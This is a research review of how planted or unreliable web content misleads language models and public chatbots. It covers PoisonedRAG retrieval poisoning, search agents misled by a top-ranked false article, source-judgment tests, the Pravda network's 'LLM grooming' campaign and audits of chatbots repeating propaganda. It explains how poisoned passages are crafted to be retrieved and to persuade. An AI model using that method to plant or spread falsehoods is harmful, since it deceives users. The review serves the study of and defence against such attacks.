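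Labels that attributed a story to an unreliable source had no effect on Mayne's models. LawZero plans to turn most training text into attributed claims. Its training method would be different from Mayne's, but the result is a reason to test the plan.

### From finetuning to pretraining

Models do not believe that Harry Potter is real, which suggests that pretraining does not ignore every sign that a text is untrue. Novels rarely come with warnings, but many other documents describe Harry Potter as a character in books and films. The finetuning data for Mayne's models lacked such documents, because almost every document about a claim told the same false story. In pretraining, that would happen mainly in a data void.

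Finetuning on thousands of documents about one claim also pushes a model's weights repeatedly in the same direction, whereas pretraining mixes documents on many subjects. The experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Mayne and colleagues found similar results when they varied the size of that set within a limited range. Training all the weights, or training them more slowly, might produce a different outcome.

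A model might also learn to use warnings if it saw enough of them during pretraining, along with other documents that confirmed which claims were false. Krasheninnikov's results make this plausible, and the team still found a weak effect in a toy version of the experiment, where they trained models from scratch on numbers. Mayne and colleagues tested the idea on a small scale with finetuning and got mixed or negative results. They suspect that current models have seen too few documents with such warnings to learn what the warnings mean.

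## Whether models that search the web check one document against others

Someone who doubts the Tarnholt article can look for other records of the dam, and so can a language model with a search tool. Searching should protect the model better than careful reading alone, because a forger who controls one document seldom controls everything a search could find. The models in the MisBelief experiments had no search tool.

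In tests of models released up to August 2025, a search tool gave little protection against false articles. After reading one, the models searched barely more than usual. Some of them judged well between two conflicting documents, but those tests supplied both documents, so the models didn't have to find them.

### Filling the list of results

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed that a small amount of planted text can control what a model reads. Retrieval software typically converts the question and every stored text into lists of numbers, then returns the texts whose numbers are most similar to the question's. Zou's team therefore wrote each planted text with one part that resembled the question, so that the software would retrieve the text, and another that led the model to a false answer, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI.

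In one experiment, researchers planted five texts supporting a false answer to each question in a database of 2,681,468 genuine texts. On one set of questions, the model gave the false answer 97 percent of the time, although the simulated attacker could not see the database or try out the retrieval software or the model. The size of the database gave little protection because a model reads only the few texts that the retrieval software ranks highest. If the system retrieves five texts, all five can be planted ones.

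*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which proposes a rival attack, points out that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that give the correct answer. Voting across passages fails in much the same situation. A model that runs its own searches can get around this by rewording its query to get a different list of results.

### Whether models look further

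In *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether models check one document against others. They generated four small imitation internets, each with 19 or 20 invented websites, containing thousands of articles that link to one another. They wrote questions about the invented events, asked a strong model to answer without searching, and discarded every question it got right, which left 587 that it could not answer from memory.

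The models had two tools, which they could use practically without limit. One searched the articles and returned titles, short extracts and site names, and the other opened an article. In one condition the search worked normally, and in the other the software placed a false article at the top of the results for the model's first search. The false article addressed the question the model had been asked and supported a wrong answer with invented details such as statistics and study names. Each model attempted every question ten times in each condition.

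| Model | Released | Correct, normal search | Correct, false article first | Share of accuracy lost | Tool calls, normal search | Tool calls, false article first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 79% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% | 1.14 | 1.13 |

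Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, almost never used the tools and got nearly everything wrong in both conditions, so their scores don't measure the effect of deception.

The false article rarely prompted extra checking, judging by the number of tool calls. GPT-5 made 0.16 more calls per question, and GPT-4o made no more. GPT-4o averaged barely one call per question, and it had to search before it could open an article. For most questions, then, it cannot have opened any article and must have relied on the titles and extracts in the search results, where the false article came first.

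More searching would not have solved every problem. In one case, GPT-5 made 162 calls while trying to put a series of regulatory events in order and still got it wrong. In another, a model made ten calls about the pricing of low-carbon computing, then replied that the data were incomplete, although several articles contained the answer. GPT-4o made six calls about standards for edge computing, far more than its average, and confidently cited standards that existed only in the false article. These are single examples, but they suggest that the models had trouble both finding information and combining it.

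The models also gave little warning that something was wrong. Shah and Ozgur asked for a confidence rating with each answer and calculated the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For GPT-5, this error rose from 0.298 with normal search to 0.641 with the false article, while accuracy fell by 47 points, from 65.1 to 18.2 percent. If GPT-5 was overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus the calibration error, and would have fallen by only about 13 points, from about 95 to about 82 percent.

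### How far the result extends

Shah and Ozgur suggest that models treat a high search rank as a sign of good evidence. That may be right, but their experiment can't separate the effect of the false article's position from the effect of its content. The false article answered the question directly, while the truth was in articles written for other purposes, and even with normal search GPT-5 failed to answer about a third of the questions. To isolate the effect of rank, they would have to place the same false article lower in the list or an equally direct true article first, and they report neither comparison.

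The comparison with people is also less precise than it looks. People answered 98 percent of the questions correctly with normal search and 93 percent with the false article, which shows that the questions were answerable. But Shah and Ozgur tested people on only a small random sample of questions from one of the four imitation internets. People also scored 33 points higher than GPT-5 without the false article, so part of the gap when it was present reflects general skill at finding information. It is fairer to compare how much accuracy fell when the false article was added, which was 5 points for people and 47 for GPT-5.

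The instructions didn't mention unreliable sources or ask the models to look for confirmation, so the experiment measures what models do by default. A company could design its product to check documents against each other more often.

Models may also decide that no search is needed. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 in *SealQA* which two countries share the longest continuous border. GPT-5 reasoned that the fact was stable and that it didn't need to look anything up, then answered Canada and the United States. The expected answer was Kazakhstan and Russia, presumably because Alaska's border with Canada is separate from the rest. A model that learned a falsehood in training could skip the search in the same way.

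### Choosing between two documents

A model that does look further has to decide which document to trust. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman tested this decision separately from searching by giving the models all the documents at the start. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various publications, from Encyclopaedia Britannica to a fan fiction site, and each carried a matching web address. The researchers instructed the models to judge the quality of the sources and disregard untrustworthy ones.

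In one task, the model received a reliable document and an unreliable one that gave slightly different figures. For instance, an encyclopedia put an agency's annual budget at $11 billion, while a character in a story recalled $9.5 billion. In another task, the only relevant document was unreliable, and the model was supposed to say it didn't know. In a third, the model summarized a reliable and an unreliable document that each contained a fact the other lacked. The table gives failure rates when the unreliable document came from 4chan, an anonymous and unmoderated forum, and any reliable document came from Britannica. The models date from May 2024 to the first half of 2025.

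| Model | Repeated a claim found only on 4chan | Failed to give Britannica's figure when 4chan contradicted it | Used the 4chan document in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |

When given both sources, o3 almost always chose Britannica over the forum, so it could tell which was better. When the forum was the only source, o3 repeated its claim almost every time, despite the instruction to abstain. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that all the models could say which sources were more reliable when asked, but often failed to act on that judgment unless another document gave them an alternative answer.

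The summaries fit this pattern, since nothing in the reliable document contradicted the extra fact. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source. It then drafted a sentence alluding to a grant program mentioned only in the story, and its final summary named the program. A forger can exploit this by inventing new details instead of disputing known ones. For example, the interview with Dr. Solvik about the design of the Tarnholt gates contradicts nothing that a newspaper would have printed.

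Searching could help with this weakness, because the model might find a second document that contradicts the first. But in Shah and Ozgur's experiment, o3 made only slightly more tool calls when the false article was present, and its accuracy fell to 16.7 percent. o3 had to find the second document itself, the websites were invented and had no reputation, and nobody had told it to judge sources. Neither study varied these conditions, so it is unclear which mattered most.

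Differences in style probably also made the choice easier. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the contradiction task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable outlet. They inserted conflicting versions of a harmless invented detail, such as the color of a politician's shirt, into the two articles. GPT-4o failed 28.8 percent of the time, compared with an average of 20.3 percent on the invented documents, and Gemini's failure rate rose from 9.3 to 24.0 percent.

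Gemini answered "I don't know" in 22 percent of cases. If Gemini's score counts these as failures, as it did with the invented documents, the model gave the unreliable outlet's version only about 2 percent of the time. When one article mentioned a yellow shirt and the other a pink one, Gemini described Reuters as more trustworthy but still declined to choose. Declining to answer is safer than repeating a forgery, but it would let a forger suppress a true answer by publishing a contradiction.

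### What makes a page persuasive

When neither website has a reputation, a model has to choose between them by their text. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied which features of a page affect that choice. They collected disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find real web pages on each side. A model then read one paragraph supporting each answer and had to pick yes or no.

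They measured a paragraph's persuasiveness by its win rate:

win rate = comparisons in which the model gave the paragraph's answer / all comparisons.

If a paragraph arguing for "yes" is compared with eight opposing paragraphs and the model answers "yes" in six of those comparisons, the paragraph's win rate is 75 percent. Each comparison was run in both orders so that a paragraph's position would not affect the result.

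Relevance to the question mattered most. In every model except GPT-4, paragraphs closer to the question in wording and meaning had clearly higher win rates. Readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference. To test cause and effect, the team then edited the paragraphs supporting "yes", using the addition of "Thanks for reading!" as a control. Adding the line "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, raised the win rate substantially, although it added no evidence. Adding scientific references, adding information or rewriting the text in a neutral tone had no effect or lowered the win rate.

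These findings help explain why the planted texts in the other experiments worked so well. Zou's team made each text resemble the question so that it would be retrieved, and the same resemblance would have made it more persuasive once the model read it. Shah and Ozgur's false article also addressed one specific question. An honest page about a dam's maintenance is rarely titled "Did gate 3 jam in March 2019?", but a forger who anticipates that question can use it as a headline.

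The study has important limits. It tested only models from 2023, and GPT-4 was already a partial exception. The instructions limited the models to the text they were given, which rules out background knowledge, and the paragraphs came without web addresses, headings or dates. The result for references seems to conflict with the MisBelief and medical experiments, where official-sounding text was more persuasive. Both findings can be right, because those experiments compared official-sounding text with casual remarks or plain statements, whereas Wan, Wallace and Klein altered ordinary web pages. The two sets of experiments also used different generations of models.

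The order of documents may matter less than Shah and Ozgur suppose. In one test, Pham and colleagues placed a single helpful document among 12, 20 or 30 unhelpful ones. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini, a model from April 2025, varied little with the helpful document's position. The number of unhelpful documents had a large effect on weaker models. With the helpful document first, GPT-4o mini answered 24.0 percent of the questions correctly when there were 12 unhelpful documents and 3.9 percent when there were 30. But these models received the full text of every document. A model working from search results may never open the lower-ranked ones, so rank could still determine its answer.

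### When searching makes answers worse

Search results can also mislead a model that would have answered correctly from memory. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, tested this with 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. They dropped the "half true" category and grouped the rest into true and false. The models could draw on 16,331 documents from the discussion site Reddit. These were ordinary political arguments, some of them slanted or mistaken, that nobody had planted for the experiment.

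All eight models were more accurate without the posts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 74.5 percent of the claims correctly from memory, 70.1 percent after reading the top-ranked post and 68.6 percent after reading the top five. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, fell from 70.0 to 66.9 and then 57.8 percent. Only o4-mini avoided a sizable loss, staying within a point of its original 63.7 percent. Reading more posts exposed the models to misleading ones more often. The software retrieved a misleading post for 21.3 percent of claims when it fetched one post, and at least one for 44.8 percent when it fetched five.

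The collection consisted almost entirely of forum posts, with no regular supply of news reports or official statistics to check them against. The experiment therefore shows that poor documents can do more harm than good, but not that searching the whole web does.

When Zeng's team gave the models only misleading posts, every model scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and accuracy fell by an average of 46.5 percent relative to answering from memory. This figure probably exaggerates the effect of the posts. The team classified a post as misleading if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict after reading it, so a post could be classified as misleading even if GPT-4 would have got the claim wrong without it. Only 788 of the claims had any such posts, and those claims may have been harder than average.

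People did better in a comparison on 64 examples, though it had only four participants, too few for a reliable estimate. The two with little political knowledge became more accurate after reading the documents, and the two with doctoral-level expertise stayed about as accurate as before.

Pham and colleagues chose questions for which Google returns conflicting or unhelpful results. Again, the confusing material occurred naturally and was not planted. Researchers revised each question until several models failed it repeatedly. The table gives accuracy on the larger set, which has 254 questions.

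| Model | Released | Without search | With search | How it searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 37.8% | 63.8% | Built-in tool |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 16.9% | 60.2% | Built-in tool |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 15.0% | 20.5% | Built-in tool |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 13.8% | 11.8% | Built-in tool |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 22.4% | 11.0% | Google results added to its prompt |

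The gains for the GPT-5 models are the best evidence here that search can work even when the results conflict. GPT-5 scored 64.6 percent on questions with conflicting results and 62.7 percent on those with unhelpful ones, so contradictions did not make its task noticeably harder. However, Pham and colleagues tested the two GPT-5 models after publishing the questions and could not prevent them from finding the answers online.

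DeepSeek-R1 lost half its accuracy when it was given a fixed set of Google results and could not search further. Most of the loss was on questions it could already answer. Its accuracy fell from 32.9 to 15.2 percent on facts that never change, but rose from zero to 5.4 percent on questions about 2025. The search method seems to matter, because GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points with its built-in search tool but lost 0.4 when it received Google results the same way DeepSeek-R1 did. A model that can reword its query after a bad result has a better chance of answering correctly than one that can only use the results it is given.

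People found these questions difficult too. Five researchers with unlimited access to Google and 15 minutes per question averaged 38.8 percent on a sample of 50, and the best scored 64.0 percent. The strongest model tested on the same sample, o3, scored 28.0 percent. When the researchers received five pages per question, one with the right answer and four with conflicting or misleading information, they averaged only 50.4 percent. The near-perfect human scores on Shah and Ozgur's questions therefore don't show how well people handle conflicting sources in general.

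### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning helped most when models had to choose between two documents. When the choice was between Britannica and 4chan, o3 and o4-mini failed 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 10.3 percent for GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models do better on all three tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, was generally the best. But o3 used the 4chan document in 40.7 percent of its summaries, twice as often as GPT-4o. Among the models that read Reddit posts, reasoning models had both the smallest drop in performance (o4-mini) and the largest drop after reading five posts (DeepSeek-R1).

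Comparisons between models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in other ways. Pham and colleagues instead varied the reasoning effort of the same model. On their hardest 111 questions, o3 answered 13 correctly at low effort (11.7 percent), 19 at medium (17.1 percent) and 16 at high (14.4 percent). For o4-mini, the counts were 7, 6 and 5 (6.3, 5.4 and 4.5 percent). Pham and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning over confusing results can amplify irrelevant information. But differences this small could easily be due to chance, so extra reasoning had no clear effect.

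### Whether instructions to check sources help

General warnings were not enough. The models that repeated claims from 4chan were told to ignore untrustworthy sources and to abstain if they lacked reliable information. The models that read Reddit posts were similarly warned that the material might be irrelevant or wrong. Neither study ran the same test without the warning, so the warnings may have helped somewhat.

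A warning about a particular document seems to work much better than a general instruction, as the experiments on Ed Sheeran's imaginary Olympic victory showed for documents in a model's input. But someone has to know that the document is false before attaching the warning, whereas a general instruction leaves the model to find the false document itself.

Shah and Ozgur propose stricter procedures, such as requiring a model to consult several independent sources, look for contradictions and lower its confidence if it finds no confirmation. They also suggest that search engines return more varied results. They did not test any of these ideas. A model required to consult several sources would need a way to recognize copies, or it could count the Tarnholt article and the newsletter that repeated it as two independent sources.

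Corrective RAG, an older system, shows how an automatic second search can go wrong. It rates the documents it retrieves and searches the web if they look inadequate. When Zeng's team gave it the Reddit documents, it searched the web in 70.1 percent of cases, but its accuracy was 37.2 percent, compared with 50.6 percent for the underlying model, Llama 2, without any documents. The team blames general pages, such as Wikipedia articles, that had little bearing on specific political claims. They did not report Llama 2's accuracy with the Reddit documents alone, so the extra search may have lowered accuracy further or partly restored it.

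### Whether a second attempt helps

Pham and colleagues also let two models attempt each of the 111 hardest questions five times, and counted a question as correct if any attempt was right. At medium effort, o4-mini's score rose from 5.4 to 16.2 percent, and o3-mini's from 2.7 to 9 percent. The models could sometimes reach the right answer, but this may not help a user, who would see several different answers and have no answer key to identify the correct one.

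The gain was also smaller than it would be if the attempts were independent. If every attempt at every question had a 5.4 percent chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one correct answer 1 − (1 − 0.054)⁵ ≈ 24 percent of the time. The actual figure was 16.2 percent, so failures clustered on the same questions. One would expect this if some questions are harder, or if repeated searches keep returning the same misleading pages.

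The newest model in any of these search experiments was GPT-5, from August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4.1 on confusing search results, which suggests that later models may do better still. But a single false article lowered GPT-5's score by 47 points, so a model that is good at finding answers in messy results can still be fooled by a well-targeted forgery. Companies also add their own search engines and filters, so audits of public chatbots are a better guide to what users encounter.

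## How often planted material misleads public chatbots

In early 2025, two groups asked public chatbots about false claims from Russian propaganda. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that chatbots repeated the claims in a third of their answers. A team of academics reported that they did so in 5 percent.

NewsGuard blamed the failures on an organized campaign to corrupt the chatbots, while the academics argued that chatbots fail mainly in data voids, where reliable documents are missing. Companies can try to block a campaign's websites, but filling a data void requires new, reliable pages.

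### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network started in April 2022, and Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024. Viginum found that an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea administers it. The sites only copy material from Russian state media, officials and sympathetic influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that they publish at least 3.6 million articles a year.

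Few people read the network's sites. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's X accounts averaged 23 followers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project suggested that the network was probably writing for AI models instead of people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The term covers planting text both in training data and in places where chatbots search.

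In March 2025, NewsGuard published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and said the network had "infected" Western AI tools. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) challenged that conclusion with their own test in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
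| Time of test | By early March 2025 | 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, with three questions on each | 13 questions, asked four times in each of two cities |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| What counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5.0%) |
| Answers that linked to Pravda sites | 56 (12.4%) | 34 (8.2%) |

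The two tests differed much less in the share of answers that linked to Pravda sites than in their failure rates. The network's pages evidently reached the chatbots in both tests, but a link did not always mean that a chatbot had accepted the claim. In the academics' test, only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a falsehood. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation. About a third, however, treated the Pravda sites as one side of conflicting reports, which gives them more credibility than they deserve.

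NewsGuard's figures also don't establish that the network caused every failure. Only 56 answers contained Pravda links, so at least 95 of the 151 failures had none. The network may still have influenced some of these, since two of the ten chatbots never cite sources and a model can use a page without linking to it. But the headline figure measures how often chatbots repeated claims that the network had spread, whether or not the network was the cause.

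### Why the failure rates differed

The wording of the questions explains part of the gap. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to generate misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. The attempts to generate misinformation produced 150 of the 450 answers, so they could have accounted for nearly all the failures, but ordinary questions also led to errors. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim when asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform, was never available in Ukraine. NewsGuard did not break down the overall failure rate by type of question, so it is unclear how much the hostile questions raised it.

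Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" instead, which does not assume that he did. Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists no Pravda links in the answers. The change of wording may have helped, but so may the timing. Publishing an audit can fill the data voids it tested, and by April a chatbot that searched for the claim could find NewsGuard's report debunking it. Later that year, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checks.

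The scoring explains less of the gap between 5 and 33 percent. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims that they flagged as disinformation. Under its rules, NewsGuard puts clear refutations in a separate category, but it counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats the claim with a caveat. In an earlier NewsGuard audit, 152 of 570 answers repeated a false claim outright and another 29 did so with a disclaimer, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. Including those 29 raised the failure rate from 27 to 32 percent. A similar difference in 2025 would account for only a small part of the gap.

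Counting refusals has a larger effect on the failure rate. NewsGuard's headline figure of 33 percent for March 2025 left out the 18.2 percent of responses in which chatbots gave no useful answer. *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that chatbots failed on Pravda claims 24 percent of the time in May, but that figure includes refusals. The comparable figure for March is 52 percent. Either the chatbots improved a great deal in two months or the questions became easier.

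The academics' figure has its own weakness, because its 416 answers came from only 13 questions. Three of the four chatbots rarely changed their answers to a repeated question, so the repetitions are little help in predicting how they would handle other claims. Two thirds of the failures came from a single chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet in an August 2025 audit by NewsGuard, which beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* summarizes, Gemini had the second-lowest failure rate of the ten chatbots, at 16.7 percent. Claude's was 10 percent, ChatGPT's was 40 percent, and the highest, for Inflection's Pi, was 56.7 percent. That audit covered the news more generally, and the versions of Gemini may have differed. Still, Gemini's ranking changed so much between the two sets of questions that such rankings are a poor guide to which chatbot is safest.

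### Whether data voids explain the failures

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the Pravda links because only some kinds of questions produced them. They took five questions from NewsGuard's report and wrote five more about obscure stories that appeared only on Pravda sites, such as one about biological laboratories in Armenia. Another three questions were about broad claims that major news outlets had debunked. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 14 came from NewsGuard's questions, 20 from the questions about obscure stories, and none from those about widely debunked claims. The team argues that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared for all kinds of questions.

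That prediction is open to doubt. Honest pages usually outweigh planted ones on well-covered subjects, so even an effective campaign would mainly affect answers about obscure subjects. An article in Lawfare similarly describes how a narrative spread through fringe websites can exploit a data void, a subject on which little reliable information is available.

The team considers this possibility and replies that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas the Pravda sites republish pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. This is a reasonable argument about the operators' intent, but a network that republishes so broadly will fill some data voids without aiming at them. A chatbot can then rely on a page the campaign put there because it finds few other sources on the subject.

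The links also show only what the chatbots found by searching. A falsehood learned in training would leave no link. Models could have learned falsehoods this way, because DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a web archive widely used for training, contains Pravda pages. Neither audit tested the chatbots with search turned off, which would have helped separate falsehoods learned in training from those found by searching.

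### Chatbots, search engines and AI summaries

Chatbots did better in a test from the summer of 2026. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard used 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each, then put all 30 to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all of which could search the web. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six corrected the false premise.

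NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it opened with a correct reply or challenged the false premise, accurately analyzed the claim or its sources at some point, and reached the right conclusion. If an answer met only some of these conditions, NPR classed it as muddled and counted it as a failure. In one case, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had circulated a video that imitated the magazine. The answer didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that Meta AI could not find official confirmation, so a reader who stopped before then would have been misinformed.

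In March 2025, the chatbots NewsGuard tested debunked only 48 percent of the Pravda claims. However, NPR's test had no hostile questions, covered different narratives and involved fewer chatbots, so the difference between the two results does not measure how much chatbots have improved.

NPR also put the questions to four search engines. For this comparison, it counted a chatbot as failing only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all, and a search engine only if every relevant link on the first page of results repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines. The standard is lenient, because a search page passes if it has one sound link among several false ones, and a chatbot passes if it adds a caveat near the end. The chatbots and search engines mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at similar rates.

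The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. They debunked the narratives more often than not, but completely failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the narratives, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing's result covers fewer than 15 of the 30 questions because it didn't show a summary for the rest. Microsoft said its summaries were based on search results. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions Bing had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them.

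Google objected that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links, and that NPR's questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. Google is right that users rarely encounter such errors. If one question in 10,000 concerned a narrative of this kind and a quarter of the answers failed, only one answer in 40,000 would be wrong for this reason, although a service that answered a billion questions a day would still give 25,000 such answers. But someone who does ask such a question can still be misled, and people are most likely to ask about a false story while it is spreading.

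NPR's article includes some support for the data-void explanation. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers also found that fact-checks in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers about the claims they cover.

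The language of a question can also affect the answer. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to state control of the Chinese media and found a similar pattern in other countries with little press freedom. NPR and Alyukov's team both asked their questions in English, which has an unusually large supply of independent reporting, so chatbots may do worse in other languages.

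### What fact-checkers found

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, published a less favorable analysis in the same month as NPR's. When its staff asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, several models gave them misinformation about AI-generated images, wars and royal disputes. This is consistent with NPR's result, since a chatbot that debunks three quarters of the false stories it is asked about still makes many errors.

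The chatbots made some of the errors before Full Fact had written about the claims and others afterward. The earlier errors fit the data-void explanation, because a new falsehood can spread for hours or days before anyone publishes a correction. The later errors are harder to explain this way, because at least one reliable page existed by then. The chatbots may not have found it, or may have found it but relied on another source.

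Images add a further difficulty, because a correction on the web is of little use unless the software connects it to the picture. In *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), the charity Full Fact describes searching with screenshots from misleading videos it had already fact-checked. Google's AI summaries misdescribed at least ten of the clips.

Full Fact's later investigation, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers more ordinary questions. Starting in mid-July 2026, the charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. None of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation associated with the more sensitive subjects. They made other mistakes, and TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes several. On 15 September,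 DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini gave a figure of 12,210 for small-boat arrivals in the first half of the year. It had subtracted July's arrivals from a running total that included 1 August, so its figure covered one day too many.

Chatbots also make errors on obscure subjects when nobody has planted false material. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes a study by the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, that compared models' answers to more than 22,000 prompts with official government information. Many answers were correct, but their quality varied considerably, especially on specialized or less common questions, and the models rarely responded that they did not know. One answer wrongly stated that a parent needs a court order to add a former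 partner's name to a child's birth certificate. An audit of how chatbots handle obscure propaganda will therefore include some errors that planted material did not cause.

### A champion hot-dog eater

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, showed that a single web page may be enough to mislead chatbots. He published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website, describing his success at a championship that did not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, according to The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*. The speed suggests that the systems retrieved the page from the web rather than learning the claim in training, as it did with bixonimania.

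An invented topic is the easiest case for a deceiver. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that search data for the topic showed a flat line, so Germain's page had almost no competition for the top of the results. There were no honest pages on the subject to contradict it, so a single planted page was enough to make the planted share 100 percent. A model also could not have learned anything about the championship in training.

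A careful reader could still have been suspicious, because a real championship would normally leave other traces, such as a local news report, a list of past winners or a ticket page. But the reader would have to search for these and treat their absence as evidence. In the search experiments with invented websites, models rarely searched much further after finding a false article.

Germain's success proves that a single page can mislead a chatbot, but not how often one would. Few people would ask about hot-dog-eating journalists, and fewer would be harmed by the answer. To profit, a deceiver needs a question that people ask but reliable sources have not answered, such as one about a new product, a small business or a private individual. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the BBC that the technique could be used to scam people or damage reputations,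 and the search consultant Harpreet Chatha pointed out that anyone can publish a list that ranks their own product first.

Google reworded its spam policies on 15 May 2026 to clarify that they also cover AI-generated answers in Search (PPC Land, 2026). Its definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the rules may appear lower in the results or not at all. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google says it was already enforcing these rules.

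The policy suits large networks better than single pages. It prohibits both republishing other sites' content without adding value and creating many sites to hide the scale of mass production, practices that closely match how the Pravda network operates. Germain's page was one original article on a personal site, so Google would have to infer that he meant to manipulate its answers. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites Cornell Tech research on how hard it is to enforce the policy at the source. The policy applies only to Google Search, so other companies do not have to make their chatbots ignore pages that violate it.

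### What a failure rate reveals about the cause

A failure rate measures how often chatbots gave wrong answers to a particular set of questions. It does not show whether a chatbot found a planted page, learned the falsehood in training, accepted the false premise of a leading question, or made something up.

Links are an imperfect way to tell these apart. NPR cites a paper from Washington University in St. Louis which found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the linked sources, so a page listed under an answer may have had nothing to do with a particular sentence in it. NPR also found that state-aligned sources appeared more often when Claude failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded. Those sources may have misled Claude, but a shortage of reliable pages could have caused both the state-aligned citations and the failures to debunk.

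Alyukov and colleagues argue that hallucination is unlikely to explain their results, because several chatbots supported the same false claims and none invented web addresses. But agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence when the question contains the falsehood. Any chatbot that accepts the premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" will give roughly the same wrong answer, even if it has never encountered a Pravda page.

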